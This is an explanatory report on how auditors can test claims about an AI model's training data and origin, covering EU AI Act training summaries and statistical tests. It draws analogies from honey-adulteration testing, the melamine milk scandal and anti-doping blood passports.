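# Verifying What an AI Model Was Trained On and Where It Came From

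## Claims about training data and model origin, and how to make them testable

The provenance of an AI model is the data, earlier models and training process used to make it. Developers often publicly claim that a model learned only from public web pages, that no customer's private messages went into it, or that they built it from scratch rather than adapting a competitor's. Copyright holders need to know whether a developer used their work, customers want to know whose model they are paying for, and safety testers need some assurance that the developer did not train on the test questions. To verify a provenance claim, an auditor who does not rely on the developer's word tests it against evidence from the model itself, its training records or the machines that trained it.

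Before testing a claim, the auditor has to work out what it asserts, which requires some knowledge of how developers make models.

### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its weights are the learned numbers that fix those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. In the simplest case training starts from random weights. The developer runs a batch of text through the function, measures how poorly it predicted each next token, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its basic form, one step is

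w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch of text, g for the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest, and how steeply) and η for the size of the step. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. A copy of the weights saved along the way is a checkpoint.

Pre-training is the long first stage of this process and uses a very large and mixed body of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to existing weights with a smaller, more selective set of examples, and costs far less. For instance, the open Polish project SpeakLeash made its Bielik model by fine-tuning a model from the French company Mistral. Bielik is therefore a derived model, meaning its weights came from changing another model's weights.

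Merging produces a derived model without any training. The developer takes two models of the same shape, A and B, and averages them weight by weight, so that w = α·w(A) + (1 − α)·w(B) for some fraction α. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) observe in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for comparing weights, that every mainstream merging method is close to a linear mix of this kind. A merged model has at least two parents, and sometimes many more.

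In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying any weights. The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability and style, but its weights have a separate history, so Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as undetectable by any comparison of weights.

A finished model file is a list of numbers with no record of how they were produced, and models made in very different ways can behave alike. Publishing the full training recipe does not prove a model's origin either. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that repeated runs with identical code and data can give different weights, so an outsider who retrains the model and gets different weights has not shown that the published recipe is false. Retraining a large model is also far too expensive to serve as a routine check.

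### What developers report about their own models

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Publishers can name a model's parent in an optional "base_model" field, but nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parentage.

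A missing entry is not evidence of concealment, since plenty of hobbyists simply never fill in the form. A wrong entry is a bigger problem, and the public record of such cases consists mostly of ones that somebody happened to catch. Bin Adil and Aamir describe three disputes:

- In June 2024 the Llama3-V project turned out to be in large part a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.
- In September 2024 volunteers compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its makers had marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that the claims did not hold up.
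- In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party was in a position to rerun the numbers.

Any fuller account is usually in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how it performs and, sometimes, what went into it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take model cards at face value because nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one, and that the cards tend to be vaguer about training data than about intended use or risks. A survey by Liang and colleagues found cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face. The big commercial developers are not much better at disclosing training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which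 scores companies on how much they disclose, places training data among the topics on which they are most opaque.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads cryptographically, though Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of models on the site use the feature. A signature ties a file to its publisher, which protects users against tampering and impersonation, but it doesn't show whether the publisher's account of the training is true.

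An auditor should expect gaps even in honest developers' accounts of how they trained a model. Aguirre and Millet argue that training is often experimental, and that competitive pressure gives developers reason to under-report how many unplanned changes they made to get a product to work. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that even an honest publisher may want to keep its data confidential.

### What the law requires them to disclose

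The European Union has gone furthest in making these voluntary accounts mandatory. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act requires every provider (roughly, the developer) of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

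How much a provider has to disclose depends on where the data came from:

- Free public datasets: the provider names each "large" one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data it used in that modality (text, images, audio or video).
- Web pages the provider scraped itself: it lists the top 10% of domain names by volume of content. Small firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
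- Commercially licensed data: it answers yes or no and ticks the modalities.
- Other private datasets: it names them only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describes them in general terms.

The total amount of data falls into one of three brackets. For text, the middle bracket runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

The template also partly covers a model's origin. A provider that has modified a general-purpose model "already placed on the Union market" must name that model, and its own summary then needs to cover only the data used for the modification. To trace all the training data, readers have to follow the links from each summary to the one before it. They can't do this fully if an earlier model has no summary, and the field for naming the original model, as worded, does not cover models that were never placed on the EU market.

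OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a completed form. Under "model dependencies", OpenAI states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training data, along with specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name. These statements are compatible because a model can start from fresh weights and still train on data from older models. Astra is therefore partly a product of distillation in the broad sense used above. Other entries are more puzzling. Where the template requires a list of domain names, OpenAI gives categories of site, such as "region-specific portals". On licensed data, it ticks neither yes nor no and adds a third box marked "Other". It says the collection of its crawled data began in about March 2013, more than two years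 before OpenAI existed, and does not explain how. Noticing these problems does not give a reader any way to check whether the answers are correct.

The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, has had the power to act since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documentation, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. Fines for breaching the summary duty go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the Commission's notice, the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly but will not check whether specific content went into the training. A copyright holder who suspects that a summary is false has to go to mediation or the courts.

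Enforcement has so far concentrated on getting providers to publish summaries at all. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq also reports that more than 30 of the recipients were companies that had published no summary. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead applies that figure to all the requests together, including those about safety.

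In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early August, the research group behind that study had counted 39, with about 20 still missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

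Those grades come from 242 questions that two assessors answer by reading the document. They measure how well a provider has filled in the form, so a well-written falsehood could score highly. Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model says the company trained it only on licensed data, the category for which the template requires the least detail. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness. Nothing in their study suggests that Bria's claim is untrue, but the form contains almost no information that could be used to test it.

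California's equivalent is AB 2013, a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the data, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The required items do not include the identity of a parent model. The statute does not provide for audits of the summaries and sets no penalty of its own.

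### Four kinds of claim

The statements in these documents fall into four types, and they differ greatly in what it takes to prove them.

An inclusion claim is a claim that the developer used certain data or a certain parent model. Examples include "The training data includes Common Crawl" and a novelist's accusation that a company trained on her books. An exclusion claim is that the developer did not use something, such as user conversations or outputs from a rival's model. A completeness claim is that a list is complete. A descent claim is about where the weights came from. The most common example is "trained from scratch", which means that the weights began as random numbers and were not derived from any other model's weights.

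One strong piece of evidence can establish that a text was in the training data. If a model reproduces a long passage that exists only in a single unpublished manuscript, then the model was trained on the manuscript or a copy of it, and an auditor can conclude this without knowing anything about the rest of the data.

An auditor cannot show that a manuscript was excluded from training just by prompting the model. If a thousand prompts reveal no trace of the manuscript, the developer may never have used it, or may have used it once, early on, and the next million training steps erased the effect. To show that the manuscript was absent, the auditor needs a record of the starting weights, every batch of data, and every training step, with some assurance that the recorded process produced the model's weights. The auditor can then search the record for the manuscript. An exclusion claim therefore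 depends on the claim that the record covers the entire training process, with no training runs left out.

The claim "trained from scratch" has the same structure, because it excludes every possible parent model. An auditor can compare the weights with those of a hundred known models, find no resemblance, and still have no evidence about a parent that its owner never released.

A single trace proving that a model was trained on certain data refutes any claim that the data was excluded, and one training item missing from a supposedly full list shows that the list is incomplete. Tests on a finished model are therefore much better at exposing false denials than at confirming true ones.

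Distillation makes all four types of claim less clear. A developer that never used a newspaper's archive directly may have trained on text from a teacher model that was trained on it. Whether that counts as "using" the archive depends on how the claim is worded, and measurement can't settle it.

### How to read a test result

An auditor usually has only a statistical signal and must judge whether it could be due to chance. Traces as clear as a manuscript repeated word for word are rare. The small invented example below defines the terms.

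Before putting each of ten articles online, a publisher writes one sentence in two equally natural versions, tosses a coin to choose which one to publish, and keeps the other secret. Later, an auditor checks which version of each sentence a model assigns the higher probability. For nine of the ten sentences, it is the published version.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find, which here means that no copy of the articles entered the training data. If so, the model's probabilities are independent of the coin tosses, and each published version has a one-half chance of receiving the higher probability. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of ten coin tosses, ten give nine matches and one gives ten, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

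A decision rule's false positive rate is how often it reports a match when there is none. If the auditor decides beforehand to report a match at nine or more out of ten, the false positive rate is 1.1%. Sensitivity is how often the rule reports a match when the developer did train on the articles, and it depends on how strong a mark the training left. If training makes the published version come out ahead 80% of the time, the nine-or-more rule catches only 38% of such models. Lowering the bar to eight raises the sensitivity to 68% but also raises the false positive rate to 5.5%. Testing more articles works better, since with a hundred articles and a bar of 62, the false positive rate stays near 1% and the rule catches almost all such models.

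With ten articles, a negative result is weak evidence that the developer didn't use them, because the test misses most models that were trained on them. A positive result with a p-value of 1.1% does not mean there is a 98.9% chance that the developer used the articles. If an auditor screens 1,000 models, ten of which were trained on the articles, the nine-or-more rule will flag about four of those ten and about 11 of the other 990, so most of the flagged models will be false positives.

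The example is also unusually easy for the auditor, because the coin tosses guarantee the figure of one half. Ordinary text involves no coin tosses, so the auditor has to estimate what a model trained without the articles would do, using comparison standards (known samples, models or data for interpreting the result). If those standards are a poor match for the case, the p-value is meaningless, however small it is.

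### What each level of access allows

The claims an auditor can test depend heavily on the access the developer grants. With access to outputs, the auditor can send prompts and read the replies, perhaps with their probabilities. With the weights, the auditor can inspect them directly and run the model privately. With training records, the auditor can examine the data, code, logs and checkpoints. The last level is access to the computing site, where an inspector can check which machines ran, for how long and what they worked on.

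| Access | Inclusion | Exclusion | Completeness | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Can show it if the trace is strong | Can refute, cannot confirm | Can refute by finding an unlisted source | Can suggest a parent or teacher, with difficulty telling which |
| Weights | Can show fainter traces | Can refute, cannot confirm | Can refute, cannot confirm | Can show copying from a parent whose weights the auditor holds; cannot detect distillation |
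| Training records | Can look the item up | Can confirm, provided the records are genuine and full | Can check that the recorded steps lead to the final weights | Can trace the weights back to their starting point |
| Computing site | Adds little | Can close the gap left by unrecorded runs | Can check that the records account for all the computing | Can check that nobody brought in weights from outside |

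Each row assumes that the auditor also has the access in the rows above it. The developer's records become evidence only when the auditor can tie them to the actual weights, because until then the auditor is still relying on the developer's statements.

Without the developer's cooperation, investigators can examine only a model's outputs and weights, and for a closed commercial model, only its outputs. Most outside investigators therefore rely on the methods that are weakest for testing claims of exclusion and completeness, the two claims that developers under legal pressure have most reason to make.

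### Rewriting a vague claim

A claim is testable if some possible observation would contradict it. Some entries in the published documents fail this test. In the Microsoft document that Blankvoort and colleagues examined, the answer to a question about the use of public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which no finding about the training data could contradict.

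"Trained only on licensed data" is better, but it doesn't specify which version of the model it covers, or whether it extends to fine-tuning and any parent model. "Licensed" could mean a paid contract or a free licence attached to a public dataset, and the Commission's notice warns that some free licences prohibit use in model training. The developer could also have generated half the data with a teacher model trained on scraped web pages. An auditor would want a more detailed claim, such as the following.

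| Statement | Type | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers the model file with this cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes), and customers' queries go to that file. | Identity | A different hash, or a different model behind the public service |
| The weights in this file started as random numbers, and no later step copied or merged in weights from another model. | Descent | A match with another model's weights that chance cannot explain |
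| This list, fixed by a hash published before training, contains every item used from pre-training to the last fine-tuning. | Completeness | A trace of any item outside the list, or computing that the records do not explain |
| Every item on the list has an entry in a register that names a licence permitting AI training, who granted it and when. | Inclusion | An item with no entry, or a licensor who did not hold the rights |
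| The list contains no copy of any work in this named catalogue. | Exclusion | One such copy |
| The list marks all AI-generated items and names the models that produced them, and the developers of those models used only licensed data. | Completeness and exclusion | An unmarked item, or a generating model whose developer used unlicensed data |

The statement about identity matters. Aguirre and Millet describe a provider that passes an audit with one model and then deploys another, and users have no way to notice the switch.

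Checking the licence register requires lawyers more than engineers, and no one can read a billion licences, so an auditor would have to check a random sample. If the auditor draws 300 items and finds a valid licence for each, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the items lack one (if 1% were unlicensed, a sample of 300 would contain no unlicensed items only about 5% of the time). In a set of a billion documents, 1% is ten million. The word "only" in the original claim rules out even one unlicensed document, so the developer ought to state in advance what share is tolerable.

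Some developers will be unable to sign the completeness statement because their early records are incomplete or a parent model came from someone else. They can still make a smaller claim that an auditor can check with far less access, such as that they hold licences for twelve named archives and used them in training.

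## How food laboratories test when fraudsters know the official method

EU law forbids adding any other ingredient to honey, so every jar sold as honey carries an exclusion claim. Like the auditor of a finished model, the chemist who tests honey has a product that contains no record of how it was made. Fraudsters can read the published test methods, and they have a strong motive to beat them because syrup is much cheaper than honey. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023), in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, put the average 2021 price of imported honey, excluding honey from New Zealand, at €2.32 a kilogram, compared with €0.40 to €0.60 for rice syrup.

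### The carbon-isotope test

Carbon has two stable isotopes, carbon-12 and the heavier, much rarer carbon-13. Plants take them up in slightly different proportions depending on how they photosynthesise. About 90% of plants, including the flowers that supply bees with nectar, use a pathway called C3. Maize and sugar cane use another pathway, C4, and end up with more carbon-13.

Chemists express the difference as a δ13C value:

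δ13C = (R(sample) / R(standard) − 1) × 1000

R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12, and the result is in parts per thousand (‰). Plant material has less carbon-13 than the international standard, so its values are negative, and a value closer to zero means more carbon-13. According to *Detection of Honey Adulteration by Liquid Chromatography—High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* (2025), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), natural honey falls between −23.5‰ and −27.5‰, and C4 plants between −9‰ and −18‰. Adding sugar from cane or maize, which are C4 plants, therefore moves a honey's value towards zero.

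The natural range is wide enough to hide a good deal of added sugar, because a honey that starts near −27‰ can shift a long way and still look normal. The official method gets round this by comparing each honey with its own protein. AOAC International's *C-4 Plant Sugars in Honey* (2023) sets out the procedure, which this standards body for laboratory methods adopted as method 998.12 in 1998 and revised in 2013. Syrup contains almost no protein, so adding it changes the sugars and leaves the protein as it was. The laboratory extracts the protein, measures it and the whole honey separately, and calculates:

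C4 sugar % = (protein value − honey value) / (protein value + 9.7) × 100

The formula comes from a mixing equation, which assumes that a fraction f of the honey is C4 sugar with a typical value of −9.7‰ and that the rest has the same value as the protein, p. The honey value h is then (1 − f)·p + f·(−9.7), and solving for f gives (p − h) / (p + 9.7).

With a protein value of −25.5‰ and a honey value of −23.5‰, the top of the fraction is −2.0 and the bottom is −15.8, so the result is 12.7%. The honey value alone would have proved nothing, because −23.5‰ is still just inside the natural range.

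According to a technical note from Picarro, a maker of isotope analysers, only results of 7% or more count as significant under the method, and laboratories report negative results as 0%. In the example, 7% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1‰ between protein and honey. Some margin is necessary because neither measurement is exact.

The protein can also be a faulty comparison standard. Genuine Manuka honey from New Zealand sometimes failed the purity test because of how laboratories prepared the protein. Rogers (2013) describes a trial in which ten laboratories investigated the problem. The proposed remedy was to filter or spin out insoluble material before extracting the protein. The laboratories' results then agreed to within about 0.2‰ for honey and 0.3‰ for protein.

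### Why rice and beet syrups leave no gap

Rice, wheat and sugar beet are C3 plants, like the flowers that bees visit. Their values run from −21‰ to −32‰, a range that includes the whole natural range of honey. If the added syrup has a value s, the mixing equation gives

h − p = f · (s − p)

When s is close to p, the right-hand side is close to zero whatever the value of f. The formula then returns roughly 0%, and better instruments can't correct this because there is no difference to measure.

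Laboratories regained some ability to detect adulteration by separating the sugars before measuring them. In genuine honey, the fructose, the glucose and the larger sugars all have similar isotope values, so a mismatch between any two suggests that one came from elsewhere. Ždiniaková and colleagues used limits that two other chemists, Elflein and Raezke, had derived from 451 authentic honeys. Fructose and glucose, for instance, should differ by no more than 1‰, a limit the JRC widened to 1.33‰ to allow for measurement error. But according to the European Commission's page *Methods for verifying honey authenticity*, last updated in April 2026, some syrups on the market match honey's isotopic composition, and no isotope test can detect them.

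### What laboratories added

Chemists responded by looking for other traces of syrup. Several compounds are common in syrup but rare or absent in honey, and high-resolution mass spectrometry measures molecular mass precisely enough to identify small amounts of them. Most of these compounds can also get into honey without fraud.

| Marker | Why it suggests syrup | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Mannose, a simple sugar | Starch-based syrups contain it | Linden, eucalyptus, jujube and chestnut honeys may contain it naturally |
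| AFGP, a sugar compound | It is characteristic of rice syrup, and chemists have not so far found it in honey | It gives no information about other syrups |
| Difructose anhydride | It forms when manufacturers heat sugar | It can form in any sugar-rich food during heating |
| Long sugar chains | They are fragments of starch that the syrup maker failed to break down or remove | Authentic honey may contain them too |
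| Ectoine, a stabiliser | Some industrial enzyme preparations contain it | Some bee feeds contain it |

Ectoine is an indirect sign of foreign enzymes. Syrup makers use industrial enzymes to break down starch and convert one sugar into another, so traces of an enzyme that does not come from bees or nectar are evidence of a factory process.

A search for markers finds only the kinds of adulteration that chemists already know about. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can also reveal unfamiliar kinds because it measures many substances at once. The instrument places the honey in a strong magnetic field and records how its atoms respond to radio pulses. Software then compares the resulting spectrum with those of honeys known to be genuine. A honey that falls outside the usual pattern is suspect even if nobody can name the substance responsible. Laboratories use mass spectrometry in the same way.

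Pollen provides a different kind of evidence because it comes from particular plants in particular places. Its absence can also be informative, since investigators have found traders who removed pollen to hide a honey's origin.

Investigators can also look for signs of fraud in trade records, without chemical tests. The European Beekeeping Association (2026) points out that Argentina has in some years exported more honey than it declared producing. The association represents producers who compete with those imports, and stocks from earlier years might explain part of the excess, but fraudsters cannot hide such a discrepancy by using a purer syrup.

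### The "From the Hives" study

The European Commission used most of these laboratory methods in an operation called "From the Hives". Between October 2021 and February 2022, authorities in 15 EU member states, Norway and Switzerland took random samples from 320 consignments of imported honey, 84% of them at border posts. The honey came from 20 exporting countries. The JRC tested every sample and classed it as suspicious if it broke any of six rules, one for isotope values and five for markers.

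It found 147 suspicious samples, or 46%. The share was 74% for China (66 of 89) and 93% for Turkey (14 of 15). All ten samples from the United Kingdom were suspicious, although the paperwork suggested that the honey may have been produced elsewhere and only processed there.

A close relative of the official isotope test, AOAC 991.41, did not help find the suspicious samples. Ždiniaková and colleagues read this as a clear indication that fraudsters no longer use maize or cane syrup. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) says more cautiously that other syrups may have replaced them "totally or partially".

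The 46% is a rate of suspected fraud, not confirmed fraud. The JRC's methods could detect a marker but could not show how much syrup, if any, it represented. The methods also fell outside the laboratory's accreditation, so a national authority might have to repeat the tests before taking action. The JRC found two to five markers in 44% of the suspicious cases and only one in the rest. The two most common grounds for suspicion, mannose and long sugar chains, may both occur in authentic honey.

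Flagging a honey when it fails any one of six rules also increases the chance of a false positive. If each rule wrongly flagged 2% of genuine honeys (an invented figure), and the errors were independent, the six together would wrongly flag about 11%. Ždiniaková and colleagues do not give a false positive rate for the combined rule. Errors of that size would fall far short of explaining a result of 46%, but a marker common in natural honey could explain much more.

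The JRC's 2025 paper also reports that the methods sometimes disagreed, with some samples passing mass spectrometry but failing isotope tests. The paper cites this as a reason to use several methods together. That is reasonable if each method detects different syrups, but false positives would produce the same disagreement. Only a trial on samples of known composition can distinguish the two explanations.

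The study also does not show that fraud had grown since the previous EU survey, in 2015–17, which found about 14% of samples suspicious. The earlier survey used fewer methods on a different selection of honeys, including honey from within the EU. According to *A Sticky Situation*, from the Irish think tank IIEA, authorities collected 2,264 samples, checked taste, pollen and basic sugar chemistry, and then sent the JRC 893 that had passed. The European Commission's breakdown of the suspicious samples adds up to 127 of those 893.

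The most damaging evidence came from outside the laboratory. Investigators from the EU's anti-fraud office (OLAF) and national authorities inspected sites and examined documents, computers and phone records. They established that exporters and importers had colluded to add syrup, disguise the botanical source and forge traceability papers. The traders had also regularly paid accredited laboratories to analyse their blends before import, a service meant to protect honest buyers, and had used the results to adapt the blends so that official tests would not detect the fraud.

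Few of the 44 operators investigated were sanctioned. The Commission's document gives the number as seven in one place and nine in another.

### Closed databases and false accusations

Profile tests depend on a database of genuine honeys, and private laboratories own most of the large ones. The European Commission warns that a genuine honey from an unusual region or plant may fail because the database contains too few like it. It also calls the method a "black box", since the definition of "sufficiently similar" is hidden in the mathematics.

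A beekeeper accused because of such a test would want to know how many honeys from the same area and season the database contains, who vouched for them, and where the laboratory set its cut-off. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep this information secret, and disclosing it could also help fraudsters. In Britain, the environment ministry, Defra, and the Laboratory of the Government Chemist commissioned a working group to decide how outsiders should examine these databases. Defra's *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* lists the group's members, including five honey-testing laboratories, public analysts, a food lawyer who is also a tribunal judge, and specialists in forensic statistics.

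TRT World's *UK's honey fraud, explained* reports that a German laboratory found eight of nine honey samples non-compliant in 2020, in tests relevant to honey sold to British shoppers. Retailers and the honey industry disputed such results, and supermarkets said they regularly test their honey and audit suppliers. The British government said there was "insufficient evidence" of fraud.

Newer DNA tests have reopened the dispute. Laboratories in Latvia and Austria compare the DNA in a honey with a reference collection, and have claimed very high rates of adulteration. Critics say the collection is comparatively small and the method has not been validated. Germany's food safety office advises against relying on these tests alone, and Pellegrin, Linsinger and Alvarellos (2026) call for trials across laboratories and comparison with existing methods.

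Commercial laboratories argue that combining several tests can make up for the limits of each. Eurofins (2026), which sells such tests, recommends combining isotope analysis, NMR, mass spectrometry, protein analysis and pollen analysis for honey from high-risk countries. This would make detection harder to avoid for a fraudster who has prepared for only one test. But a genuine, rare honey could fail two profile tests for the same reason if both databases lack honeys like it. Authentic samples from the producer's region might settle such a case, but further tests would not.

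Juraj Majtán, who runs a bee-products laboratory at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, says that no current method can establish with certainty that a honey is fake. His statement appears in iDNES.cz's *Falešný med, olej i alkohol. Potravinové podvody způsobují stomiliardové škody ročně*, a Czech article that draws on the BBC.

### The EU's unfinished official methods

The EU still has no harmonised method for detecting adulterated honey. *Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2024) requires the European Commission to set methods by 14 June 2028. Until then, national authorities are to use internationally validated methods "whenever possible".

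The JRC is preparing the new methods in a project called HarmHoney. Beekeepers are supplying honey of known origin, and yumda's *Honey samples against honey adulteration* (2025) reports that the German Beekeepers' Association collected about 100 samples. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Beekeeping Association in a letter, *Protection of the European honey market* (2026), that the project had entered validation between laboratories, with results due by the end of 2027. The Commission had not yet decided whether to set up an EU reference laboratory for honey.

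In its reply, the European Beekeeping Association complained that border posts often detect suspicious consignments but cannot refuse them, because the tests they use have no legal standing. The Commission had already acknowledged in 2023 that official controls and sanctions need a validated and accredited method. The association also expects standardisation and legal adoption to take two to three years after validation. On that estimate, the methods would reach routine use no earlier than the end of 2029, well after the legal deadline.

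Labelling rules have changed faster. Since 14 June 2026, labels on blended honey must name every country of origin and give the percentage from each, according to Apimondia's *EU, New Rules for Honey Labelling* (2026). Under the directive, sellers calculate these percentages from their own traceability documents, so a forged document produces a false label that still meets the format rules. Rules on pollen content and on tracing honey through the supply chain are due by June 2029.

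### Melamine and the nitrogen test

Dairies buy milk partly for its protein, and the reference method for measuring protein does not measure it directly. The Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl published the method in 1883. The analyst boils a sample in concentrated sulfuric acid, which breaks down the proteins and turns their nitrogen into ammonium. Adding alkali releases the nitrogen as ammonia gas. The analyst distils this off, captures it and measures it by titration. For milk, the last step is

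protein = nitrogen × 6.38

The factor is 6.38 because milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen by mass (1 / 6.38 ≈ 0.157). Fat and milk sugar contain no nitrogen, and ordinary milk has only a little from other sources such as urea, so the estimate works well as long as nobody has tampered with the milk.

Melamine is an industrial chemical used in plastics. Its formula is C₃H₆N₆, and the six nitrogen atoms make up two-thirds of its molecular mass (84 of 126 units). Melamine contains no protein, but acid digestion still releases its nitrogen, so the final multiplication gives a protein figure that is too high.

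In 2008, a scandal broke in China over suppliers who had watered down milk to sell more of it. Watering milk down lowers its protein content, so they added melamine to restore the nitrogen reading. The melamine formed crystals and stones in infants' kidneys, and the authorities eventually counted about 300,000 sick children and six deaths. The test's weakness was already known, because in 2007 American investigators had found melamine added for the same purpose to wheat gluten imported from China for pet food.

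Regulators responded by testing for melamine itself. In October 2008 China issued a national standard for detecting it in raw milk and dairy products by chromatography and mass spectrometry, and in 2010 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted maximum levels. These tests are sensitive, but they can't detect other nitrogen-rich compounds.

A more general safeguard already existed, in which the analyst adds an acid to make the protein in milk clump together, filters out the clumps, and measures the nitrogen in the solid and the liquid separately. Small molecules such as melamine stay mostly in the liquid, so their nitrogen is not counted as protein. This takes more work than a single nitrogen reading, and buyers who trusted their suppliers had seen little reason to pay for it.

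### When someone can supply the proxy separately

People measured nitrogen as a proxy for protein because it normally accompanies protein. A test of a proxy fails once somebody can supply the proxy without the thing it stands for. Melamine supplied nitrogen without protein, and rice syrup has the carbon ratio of nectar but contains no nectar. Neither fraud required interfering with the laboratory, and even a perfectly accurate measurement would have given the wrong answer.

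Publishing a method makes this kind of failure more likely, but secrecy also causes problems, as the dispute over honey databases shows. A better defence is to choose evidence that is hard to produce without doing what the claim describes. Separating out the protein before measuring nitrogen helps with this. Comparing a trader's sales with the output of the hives also helps, because it can expose honey that no beekeeper produced, even if the isotope value matches.

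The name an AI model gives when users ask who made it is a similar proxy. It often matches the model's origin, but a developer can change the answer without changing where the weights came from. A developer who can run an auditor's test in private can also keep adjusting the model until it passes, as the honey traders did. An auditor can make this harder by keeping some of the comparison standards secret.

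## How anti-doping, nuclear safeguards and emissions testing combine checks

Anti-doping agencies, nuclear inspectors and vehicle regulators all deal with people who, like honey traders, know the official test and have a reason to beat it. They now combine several kinds of check, and many of the additions followed scandals in which the existing tests gave accurate readings that led to false conclusions.

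### Testing athletes for drugs and for their effects

The older approach in anti-doping is direct detection, in which a laboratory looks for a prohibited substance in an athlete's urine or blood. A clear positive is strong evidence, but testers have to take the sample at the right time. Erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, can become undetectable within days, while the extra cells keep carrying oxygen to the muscles for weeks.

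The Athlete Biological Passport, in use since 2009, looks for those lasting effects. It is a record of an athlete's blood and urine values over several years. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* lists two primary blood markers, the concentration of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) and a figure called the OFF-score:

OFF-score = Hb − 60 × √Ret

Hb is haemoglobin in grams per litre and Ret is the percentage of red cells that are newly formed. When an athlete stops taking EPO, the body has more red cells than it needs, so it makes fewer new ones. Ret falls while haemoglobin is still high, and the score rises. If an athlete goes from 150 g/L with 1% new cells to 165 g/L with 0.4%, the score rises from 90 to 127.

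Healthy people differ a good deal in these values, so a limit loose enough for everyone would miss most doping. The passport instead starts from the population and shifts towards the athlete's own history as samples accumulate, using Bayes' rule. A simplified version with invented figures shows how. Suppose haemoglobin averages μ = 150 g/L across athletes, with a standard deviation of τ = 10 between athletes and σ = 5 between samples from the same athlete. After n samples with an average of x̄, the best estimate of this athlete's normal level is

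m = (μ/τ² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

and 99% of new readings should fall within

m ± 2.58 × √(σ² + 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²))

Before the first sample, the range is 121 to 179. After five samples that average 142, it narrows to 128 to 156. A reading of 165 would be unremarkable in an athlete with no earlier samples, but it is well outside this athlete's range. The official model also accounts for sex, age, type of sport and time at altitude, according to the review *Athlete biological passport* (2024).

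*The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* explains that the software flags a single value if natural variation would produce one so extreme at most once in 100 samples, and a sequence of values if the figure is once in 1,000. Athletes who give many samples will sometimes trigger a flag by chance. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes an athlete with 43 valid samples. If readings were independent, a clean athlete would have about a 35% chance of at least one haemoglobin flag over that many samples. This athlete had two, one of them after a legal blood donation. The passport is meant to find changes that population limits miss, so the fact the paper stresses, that no value was unusual for the general population, is weak evidence of innocence.

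Experts therefore review flagged profiles. They can attribute a profile to natural variation or illness, call for more testing, or conclude that it shows clear features of doping, according to an article in the National Law Review. The passport is also less sensitive to small doses, as *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* notes. Authorities partly compensate by using suspicious profiles to decide whom to test directly, and when.

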